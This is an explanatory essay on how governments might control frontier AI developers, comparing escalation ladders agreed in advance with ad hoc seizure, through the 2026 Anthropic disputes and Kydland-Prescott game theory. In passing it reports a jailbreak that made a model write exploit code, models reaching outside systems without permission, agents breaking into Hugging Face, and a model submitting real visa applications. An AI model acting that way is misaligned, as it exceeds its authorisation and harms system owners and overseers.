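# State control of AI developers: rules agreed in advance versus emergency seizure

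## What would it mean to agree on state control in advance?

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The California law *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

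AI developers are private companies, but governments increasingly treat their products as a matter of national security. A model that writes ordinary software can also find weak points in a rival's computer network, so armed forces and intelligence agencies want it. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute over whether the company could prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. That dispute, and the government's temporary restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, brought the question of when and how a state should take control of an AI developer from specialist circles into ordinary politics.

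To agree on state control in advance, a legislature would write an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly strong powers over an AI developer, each tied to a condition (the trigger) that permits or requires the state to use it. The alternative is ad hoc seizure, in which the government would wait for the crisis and then take control with whatever powers it had, without an agreed procedure.

### What there is to control

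"Nationalization" usually means that the state takes ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from mid-2026, treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a range of state control, and gives more weight to who holds the models, who may use them and who decides when they are released.

Release is the most visible of these. A state may want to decide whether a model goes on sale at all, or it may care more about who can use the model and for what. Anthropic gave access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. A government could impose a similar list of approved users.

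State control could also extend to the model weights, the files of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Custody of the weights therefore matters both to a government that fears theft and to one considering taking the model for itself. Computing power is another means of control, because training a frontier model requires a very large stock of specialized chips. Staff are harder to take over, because although a state can demand security clearances, it cannot easily make researchers do good work for an employer they did not choose. The Cairo Review makes this point about China, where a nationalized laboratory that lost its best people could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

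The last question is ownership, though a state can control a company without owning it. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law, lets the president compel companies to accept contracts for national defense and direct the supply of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, observes that a government might use the act to take up so much computing power that no private company could train a frontier model, which would come close to nationalization without any transfer of shares. Whether the act permits this is contested. A small stake can also give a government considerable power. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special stake to stop the closure of an unprofitable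 plant.

### A sample ladder

The following ladder is an illustration, not the law of any country. Each of its six rungs gives the state more control than the one before.

| Rung | What the state may do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | Require the developer to disclose large training runs, risk assessments and serious incidents | The developer starts to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
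| 2. Testing | Send its own evaluators to examine the model before release | The developer's tests show the model nearing a listed danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon |
| 3. Block on release | Forbid release, or confine it to approved users | The state's tests confirm the danger and the developer's safeguards do not contain it |
| 4. Supervision | Place inspectors in the company, approve each large training run, set security rules for the weights | Someone steals the weights, the model escapes the developer's control, or the developer defies a block |
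| 5. Temporary management | Appoint administrators to run the models and data centers for a fixed period | The developer cannot or will not end an imminent risk of mass deaths |
| 6. Takeover | Transfer the company to public ownership, with compensation | The period runs out, the danger remains, and the legislature votes for the transfer |

The lowest rungs of such a ladder already exist in some places. California law requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. AI developers are also familiar with tying responses to thresholds. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes "frontier safety policies", in which developers commit in advance to particular safety measures if a model crosses a dangerous capability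 threshold, and proposes fitting these policies into China's system for managing emergencies. However, a company that writes its own thresholds can usually change them. California requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, but they may change it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

The spacing of capability thresholds matters as much as their number. For a hypothetical government-run project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends requiring staff to report a capability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop. Without that gap, officials would first hear of a danger just as the rules required them to act.

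Suppose that a model escapes its developer's control and starts breaking into hospital computers. With a ladder in force, the company knows whom it must tell and how soon, inspectors arrive under a power published in advance, and any administrators who may follow must leave by a set date. Without one, officials search for a usable power in laws written for other purposes. The Cairo Review lists export controls, security classification, government purchasing and the Defense Production Act as likely candidates. The developer learns the terms when the order arrives, and perhaps nobody has decided when control will end. Improvisation does have an advantage here, because the drafters of the ladder may never have considered hospitals, or a model that copies itself abroad before the inspectors arrive.

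Most real arrangements would fall somewhere between the two. A legislature can pass a standby law, which creates powers ahead of time and leaves the government to judge when to use them. How much such a law settles depends on its triggers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put before the U.S. Congress, would have the Department of Energy prepare options "including potential nationalization" in case artificial superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The bill defines superintelligence at some length, but it contains no test of likelihood. Two energy secretaries could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, both within the law. (The department would also only be drawing up options, so this is at most the outline of a top rung.)

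Winter and Bullock (2026) defend a deliberate version of the middle course in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal authorities they may need later. They argue that nobody yet knows what the most powerful systems will do and that capable institutions take years to build. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) combines the two approaches in its August 2026 blueprint for a federal law. The blueprint proposes fixed safety standards for normal times and an emergency power for threats those standards can't handle. A court would promptly review the use of that power.

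### How a promise of this kind can fail

A ladder of state controls agreed in advance is a promise that people who may not yet hold office will have to keep, and they may have good reasons to break it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best when it is announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government that wants private investors to pay for data centers might promise never to seize a company that follows the rules. Once the data centers are built, the government no longer needs the promise to attract that investment, so it has less reason to avoid seizure. Investors who expect this will hold back from the start.

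A commitment is any arrangement that prevents the government from departing from its announced plan or penalizes it for doing so. Some commitments are easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo, though a later legislature can repeal it. A plan is credible to the degree that other people have reason to expect the government to follow it.

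An override is any departure from the ladder. In overreach, the state acts earlier or more strongly than the ladder allows, for example by sending in administrators when the rules permit only a test. In forbearance, a trigger is met and the state does nothing. This might happen when a model fails its safety test but the armed forces or the stock market have come to rely on it.

People who worry about state control tend to focus on one of these failures and forget the other. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, was concerned about overreach when he warned conservatives that a future Democratic administration would use the regulations they were considering against them (The Next Web, 2026). Michael Bloomberg's complaint about public stakes in AI companies is more relevant to forbearance. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that a government that owns shares stops being simply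 a regulator and becomes an investor with an interest in profit. That interest would give it a reason to overlook a failed test.

A safeguard against the state misusing its powers can make it more likely to act too late, and vice versa. If a judge must approve every block on release, a minister cannot shut down a company on a whim, but one who is reluctant to act has an excuse for delay, and the model may spread in the meantime. If the law instead lets officials act on suspicion alone, they cannot claim that they lack authority, but it becomes easier to use the law to punish a company for annoying the president. A public shareholding might worsen both problems, since it gives the state a way to interfere in the company and a reason to overlook its failings.

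Developers and the public also need to believe different parts of the promise. Developers need to believe that compliance will protect them, and they have some grounds for doubt. Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, told his peers in June 2026 that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize", according to Fortune (2026). A company that expects to lose everything whatever it does has little reason to report its own accidents. The public needs to believe that the state will act against a rich and useful company when the trigger is met. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue that Americans do not trust AI and that only swift legislation can restore that trust.

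Allies want to know whether a US takeover of AI developers would cut them off from models they use every day. The Cairo Review warns that each increase in Washington's discretionary power makes open-source models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to foreign users. One response is to give allies a share in AI development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses an American-led public-private partnership with allied countries as an alternative to purely corporate development. Rival states are the hardest to reassure. Beijing may see a takeover meant to contain a dangerous model as the start of a weapons program, and a published ladder would reassure China only if its government believed that Washington would follow it.

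### The range of opinion

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expected the United States to move gradually toward "soft nationalization", a growing set of government controls over companies that stay in private hands. They thought a full takeover unlikely because the industry was too large, too dependent on private money and too entangled with the rest of the economy. Those obstacles could shrink quickly if officials came to believe that superintelligence was close and dangerous. Two years later the Cairo Review described soft nationalization as "already underway" and full nationalization as still an option in a crisis. It expected the next steps to come less from legislation than from ad hoc responses to successive crises.

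Others want the state to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed half public ownership in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, advocates ad hoc seizure, in which the state would use the Defense Production Act to take the companies outright and pay their owners nothing. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would turn the two companies into public laboratories only if investors abandoned them. Their trigger is financial collapse rather than a dangerous model.

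Opposition also comes from several camps. Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, rejects both "hard" and "soft" control. He expects that under either, officials would pick winners, companies would compete for political favor, and the state would influence what models may tell their users. He prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. On the left, Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI is a tool for cheapening labor and that changing its owner would not alter this. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that light regulation can last, but they regard a national project to race ahead as unacceptably dangerous. They want countries to build a shared ability to halt frontier development before anyone has decided to use it.

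This argument is mostly about whether the state should take control, and much less about how. An opponent of nationalization could still favor a ladder, because it also limits what the government may do. Ackerman might well see one as too favorable to the companies.

Beier and MacCarthy come close to holding two conflicting views on procedure. They want clear laws from Congress in place of "ad hoc, executive-led decisionmaking", yet they predict that a president who keeps unrestricted power over exports will ignore any new framework. The first view implies that rules enacted in advance bind later governments better than improvisation does, because courts, legislators and companies can hold officials to them. The second implies that an emergency serious enough to raise the question of a takeover would also be serious enough for a government to set the rules aside.

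## What happened when the US government improvised in 2026?

In 2026 the United States had no escalation ladder for AI developers, so officials who wanted to compel one of them had to improvise. They did so in February and again in June, both times to compel Anthropic.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the February dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon would accept no restrictions on how it used Anthropic's Claude models. Officials reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get the models on the Pentagon's terms. The act lets the president force a company to accept a defense contract and put it ahead of other orders. The government still pays, and the owners keep the company. The 1950 text also included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. It is much less clear that the act lets a president remove a supplier's conditions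 of use or order a version of a product that the supplier does not sell.

The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, instead designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defense contracts. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), no American company had received it before. The designation fit badly with the threat to compel Anthropic, since it makes little sense to exclude a model as too risky to buy if the military cannot do without it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers reportedly kept helping the National Security Agency (NSA) use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations.

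The courts then disagreed. In August a federal court in California found one version of the designation unconstitutional because it retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The company therefore remained a designated risk, and getting to this point had taken about seven months. A government that improvises often has several overlapping powers to choose from, and a court that strikes down its use of one may leave the others available.

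### From the June order to the June letter

While that case went on, President Trump appeared to rule out compulsory control over AI releases. His June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as "covered", and the NSA director would decide with the help of a classified benchmark. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Lobbying had reportedly cut that period from 90 days.

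The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only the section that creates the voluntary framework, though many people took it as a promise. A later clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law, and another prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. A company that relied on the disclaimer was relying on a statement of policy that the president could change at any time.

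Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House.

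At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a government license before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online.

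Lutnick lifted the restriction in two steps. On June 26 he allowed a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. According to the letter granting this access, Lutnick had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On June 30 he withdrew the controls, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time offline at 18 days.

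### Was using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Using one to restrict access to an American AI model for every foreigner in the world was new.

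The grounds Lutnick cited did not fit the case well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two. The first was a rule about military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered all foreign nationals, so it applied to a French hospital as much as to a Russian spy agency, and Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second was a statute that permits "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

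Both depend on whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone in Paris who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights. To cover foreigners inside the United States, Commerce had to rely on the concept of a "deemed export", which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's country. Under Commerce's 2016 rule, potential access to technology is not a release, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls.

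Commerce could reply that access to a model may leak some of its technology, because a rival can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. But engineers can also work backward, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, and the export rules still exempt finished programs from the deemed-export rule. That comparison damages Commerce's case, because if access is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict access by foreigners inside the country.

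The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, calling it a burden on innovation. Thirteen months later, the department that had issued the rule needed legal authority over a model and had to stretch other provisions that fit less well.

### Evidence, decision and review

Commerce did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained it and printed it on June 16. The letter contained no details of the danger. On the night of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

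Most of the public technical evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to make the problem look small. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration of an attack. If those results are right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the restriction kept from them. Officials could answer that on June 12 the model was three days old and nobody knew how much further the technique would go.

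Anthropic then trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. By Anthropic's account, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, Commerce's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

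Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He testified that no interagency review took place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy help review ordinary license applications, but an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which he did not describe in detail.

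Anthropic had few ways to appeal. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency in court. A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on such grounds on June 23, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had restricted them.

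In the negotiations, Anthropic committed to giving government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, and supplying staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued older work, and Anthropic does not describe it as a condition for getting Fable back. The framework was still legally voluntary, but developers had now seen what might happen to a company that stayed out. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the path in the June order.

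### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The voluntary framework took shape at a White House meeting with the leading AI companies on August 4. Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that the administration kept the text private. Only the largest companies can read it, so it gives little guidance to anyone else. On September 9, a group of advocacy organizations asked the president to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

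By late September Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems without permission. The president's response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

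- controls on what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use;
- an internal team to check that those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator to check them again;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord creates no regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. The signatories disagreed about how much it settled. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

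On October 4 Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's responsibility for it. Its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on December 3. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Their commitment on the board review was weaker. They "will aim to" hold that meeting by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026),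 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. When the auditor reports, the findings go to a committee of the company's own board.

| Measure | Legal force against the developer | Limits on the government |
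|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain-risk designation (February) | Yes: the developer can lose defense business without its consent | Procurement law and the Constitution, which courts can enforce |
| Executive order (June 2) | None: participation is voluntary | The president can revoke it, and nobody can sue to enforce it |
| Export-control letter (June 12) | Yes: breaking the license requirement is an offense | Export law and the Constitution, with narrow court review |
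| Review framework (August) | None: participation is voluntary | Hard to judge while the text is private |
| Accord (September) and its deadlines (December) | None: a public promise without a penalty | None |

Only the designation and the letter had legal force against a company, and neither was based on a published rule about AI. The order and the accord, which officials did publish in advance, did not require the companies to do anything.

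### How well did improvisation work?

Critics first point out that only ten days separated the disclaimer from the letter. Legally, Lutnick broke no promise, because the order had preserved his powers. But by June 12 the order no longer did much to reassure developers, and they have reason to discount the next reassurance too. The administration's excuse is that its voluntary framework was not due until August, so no agreed procedure existed when the Amazon report arrived. That is fair, but it also means the government announced a policy of restraint when compulsion was the only tool it had for an emergency.

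The missing criteria did more practical harm. Commerce never explained how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The public reason for lifting the controls was no clearer. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Given so little explanation, some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its fight with the Pentagon. Nobody outside the government can rule that out, and published criteria would have made the suspicion easier to test.

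After the crisis, Anthropic began drafting its own criteria with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others can find it. This is close to the kind of trigger a ladder needs, although the regulated companies are writing it. If Anthropic's test results are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure.

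The European Union won access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes his remark and also points to a presidential memorandum of June 5, which told national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which American forces depend. A week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off allied governments that were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

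The government's best defense is that it moved quickly. Lutnick acted three days after the release, restored access for important users two weeks later, and ended the restrictions within three weeks. A law that required formal testing before any block might have left a dangerous model online for longer. On the illustrative ladder, the state limits a model to approved users only at the third rung, after its own tests confirm the danger. In June the block came first, and the public learned of the testing afterward. That order is defensible for a threat that could spread over a weekend, as long as someone has to justify the block soon after it is imposed.

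There is little evidence for another argument defenders can make, that officials asked companies to cooperate before compelling them. The June 2 order invited the whole industry to cooperate, and Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before the launch. Yet Anthropic's timeline includes no request to repair or withdraw the model before the letter arrived. A clearer example came later in June, when OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request, but by then OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic.

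The quick reversal is also weaker evidence than it looks, because access is unusually easy to give back. Anthropic kept its weights, managers, staff and owners throughout, and could restore Fable 5 in a day. A seized company would be much harder to return, since researchers might have left, officials might have copied the weights, and the armed forces might have come to depend on the models. Anthropic obeyed within hours, so nobody learned how far officials would have gone if it had refused. The episode also didn't test a ladder, because Lutnick never had to choose between acting on a report that alarmed him and obeying a statute that required him to wait.

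## Why would a government break a promise it meant to keep?

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a competent, well-informed government with good intentions will still abandon a good plan if it is free to choose again later. A broken promise therefore doesn't have to mean that the government was insincere or that voters have since put someone worse in office. The paper helped win Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

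Before 1977, discretion, the freedom to pick the best action at each moment, seemed at least as good as any binding rule. The economist Stanley Fischer's survey *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* describes the reasoning behind this view, which was that a central bank could take any sensible action a rule would require without being bound by the rule.

That view overlooks time inconsistency. Like the investors in data centers, people act on what they expect the government to do later, and by the time it chooses, their decisions are in the past. The government therefore has no reason to consider how the expectation of its choice shaped them, although that effect may have been the most important one. Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if it is the best choice at every date, given what has already happened. (The word is confusing, because a government that is consistent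 in this sense is the one that breaks its promises.)

Kydland and Prescott's "Rules Rather than Discretion" gives two examples. A state grants patents to encourage invention, but once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it. Inventors who expected the state to do that would have less reason to invent. The second example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government can announce that it will never pay for levees there, but once the houses stand, protecting them is worth the cost. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees.

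Both examples have counterparts in the control of AI developers. If a state seized a developer that had followed the ladder, it would be breaking a promise of restraint, just as it would by withdrawing patents. We call this overreach. Forbearance corresponds to the flood plain example, in which the government fails to carry out a threat.

Neither failure requires bad motives. Kydland and Prescott say policymakers should not have discretion, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasizes how surprising the result was, since the problem appears even when households are identical, no interests conflict and there is no greedy ruler.

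### The inflation example

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the problem into a model small enough to solve by hand. A government chooses the inflation rate, π, after people have agreed wages and bought bonds on the basis of the rate they expect, πᵉ. Inflation is costly, but a surprise burst of it can reduce unemployment for a while and shrink the real value of the government's debts. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

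L = aπ²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

Here a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit from a surprise. A government that is free to choose takes expectations as given. Raising inflation slightly adds harm at a rate of aπ and benefit at a rate of b, so the government raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a.

The public can do the same calculation, so it expects inflation of b/a. Inflation at that rate then surprises no one and brings no benefit, leaving only the harm, a(b/a)²/2 = b²/(2a). If a binding promise had held inflation at zero and people had believed it, the loss would have been zero. With a = 1 and b = 4, for example, a government not bound by a promise ends up with 4 percent inflation and a loss of 8.

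A government that sincerely promises zero inflation still has a reason to break the promise. Once people expect zero, it can choose inflation of b/a instead, and the surprise reduces its loss to −b²/2a, which is lower than if it had kept the promise. Barro and Gordon call this gain the temptation. The public sees the temptation too, so it does not believe the promise. Barro and Gordon's earlier paper, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), describes discretion as policy that offers no guarantees about the government's future behavior.

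### A disclosure game

The same logic applies to a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in its own model and must decide whether to report it or hide it. If the developer reports it, the state can keep to the ladder, perhaps by testing the model and limiting its release, or seize the company. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and higher is better.

| Outcome | Developer gets | State gets |
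|---|---|---|
| Developer reports, state keeps to the ladder | 5 | 4 |
| Developer reports, state seizes the company | 0 | 6 |
| Developer hides the capability | 2 | 1 |

Solving the game starts with the last decision. After a report, the state gets 6 from seizure and 4 from keeping its promise, so it seizes. The developer expects this and hides, because hiding gives it 2 and reporting would give it 0. The developer therefore gets 2 and the state gets 1, although both would have done better if the developer had reported and the state had kept its promise. The state ends up 3 worse off than if it had been unable to seize.

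The developer may hide even if it isn't certain of seizure. If it thinks the state will keep its word with probability p, reporting is worth 5p on average, so it reports only when p is above 40 percent.

Now suppose the state faces a penalty for breaking the promise. Seizure is then worth 6 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 2 makes it worth less than 4. The state keeps to the ladder and gets 4, and the developer reports and gets 5. The state never incurs the penalty, and it is better off for having agreed to it. But the penalty has to hurt the people who make the decision. Compensation from the Treasury may not deter a minister who will never have to raise the money.

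The state could instead try to make hiding riskier for developers. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such a threat works only if the state can find out what a developer has hidden. If the state would discover one hidden capability in five, a developer that expected seizure would report only if it would lose more than 10 from the punishment for hiding. Even then, the state would seize the company after learning about the danger, and that prospect would discourage people from starting frontier developers.

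Outsiders have difficulty discovering what an AI company's systems can do before they are deployed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI companies, assumes that outsiders can observe a company's internal capabilities before deployment only after a delay. American law does little to shorten that delay. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad legal duty to tell the public about alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. California requires reports of critical incidents. But according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organization GovAI, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, state officials said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer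 and Presta, 2026) concludes that companies mostly decide for themselves what to report and when.

Some companies report anyway, which the simple game does not predict. Only months after the Commerce Department had restricted its models, Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the government's response as more important than the applications. Still, the applications were on a government server, where somebody might have found them. A capability that only the company's researchers have seen leaves no such record, so this case is weak evidence that developers would report one.

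The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. Days later, Michael argued in an interview that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). The government had used export controls against Anthropic in June. A developer deciding whether to trust the new process could reasonably take that into account.

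Officials may have noticed the problem. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a blog post by the software company Emergent, reports that the task force changed its approach in November and advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents for the next 12 months. The source is weak, so the details may be wrong. If the account is right, the advice would reduce the legal risk of reporting but would not prevent a takeover.

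### Can reputation take the place of a binding rule?

The discussion so far has covered only a single decision by the state. If the state expects to face many, it may keep its promise for the sake of its reputation, even if no law or penalty forces it to.

Suppose that the disclosure game repeats every year, and that after one broken promise every developer hides its discoveries forever. A state that keeps its word gets 4 every year. One that breaks it gets 6 this year and 1 in every later year, so it gains 2 now and loses 3 a year from then on. Let δ be the value the state places on next year's results as a share of this year's. Keeping the promise pays if

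4/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.4. Most governments would pass that test in a quiet year.

The result depends heavily on how long distrust lasts. Barro and Gordon assume that the public punishes a broken promise for just one period and then trusts the government again. In the disclosure game, the state would then gain 2 this year and lose 3 only next year, so it would keep its promise only if δ were at least two-thirds. Barro and Gordon admit that their theory can't satisfactorily determine how long the punishment will last.

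In their model, losing trust for one period is too weak a threat to hold inflation at zero. The lowest rate the government can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). With a = 1, b = 4 and δ = 0.5, that is about 1.3 percent, compared with 4 percent under discretion and zero under a binding rule. Applied to AI, this suggests that a government relying on reputation alone should promise only as much restraint as it will later want to exercise. Developers would be right to disbelieve a ladder that ruled out temporary management in every circumstance, but they might believe one that allowed it for 90 days.

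A government may also break its promise because it sees the takeover as the last move in the game. Barro and Gordon point out in a footnote that reputation cannot hold a government to its promises if everyone knows when the game will end. Nobody can punish a promise broken in the final round, so the government breaks it. Because everyone expects this, the government has no reputation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A state that believes it is about to take control of the decisive technology might see itself in that final round. So might a president in the last months of a term, since the next administration would bear most of the distrust.

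Uncertainty about the ending does less damage. Suppose the state values next year at 0.9 of this one, but the takeover might end its dealings with private developers altogether. If developers would never trust the state again after a broken promise, concern for its reputation still gives the state enough reason to keep the promise as long as the chance that those dealings continue is above about 44 percent.

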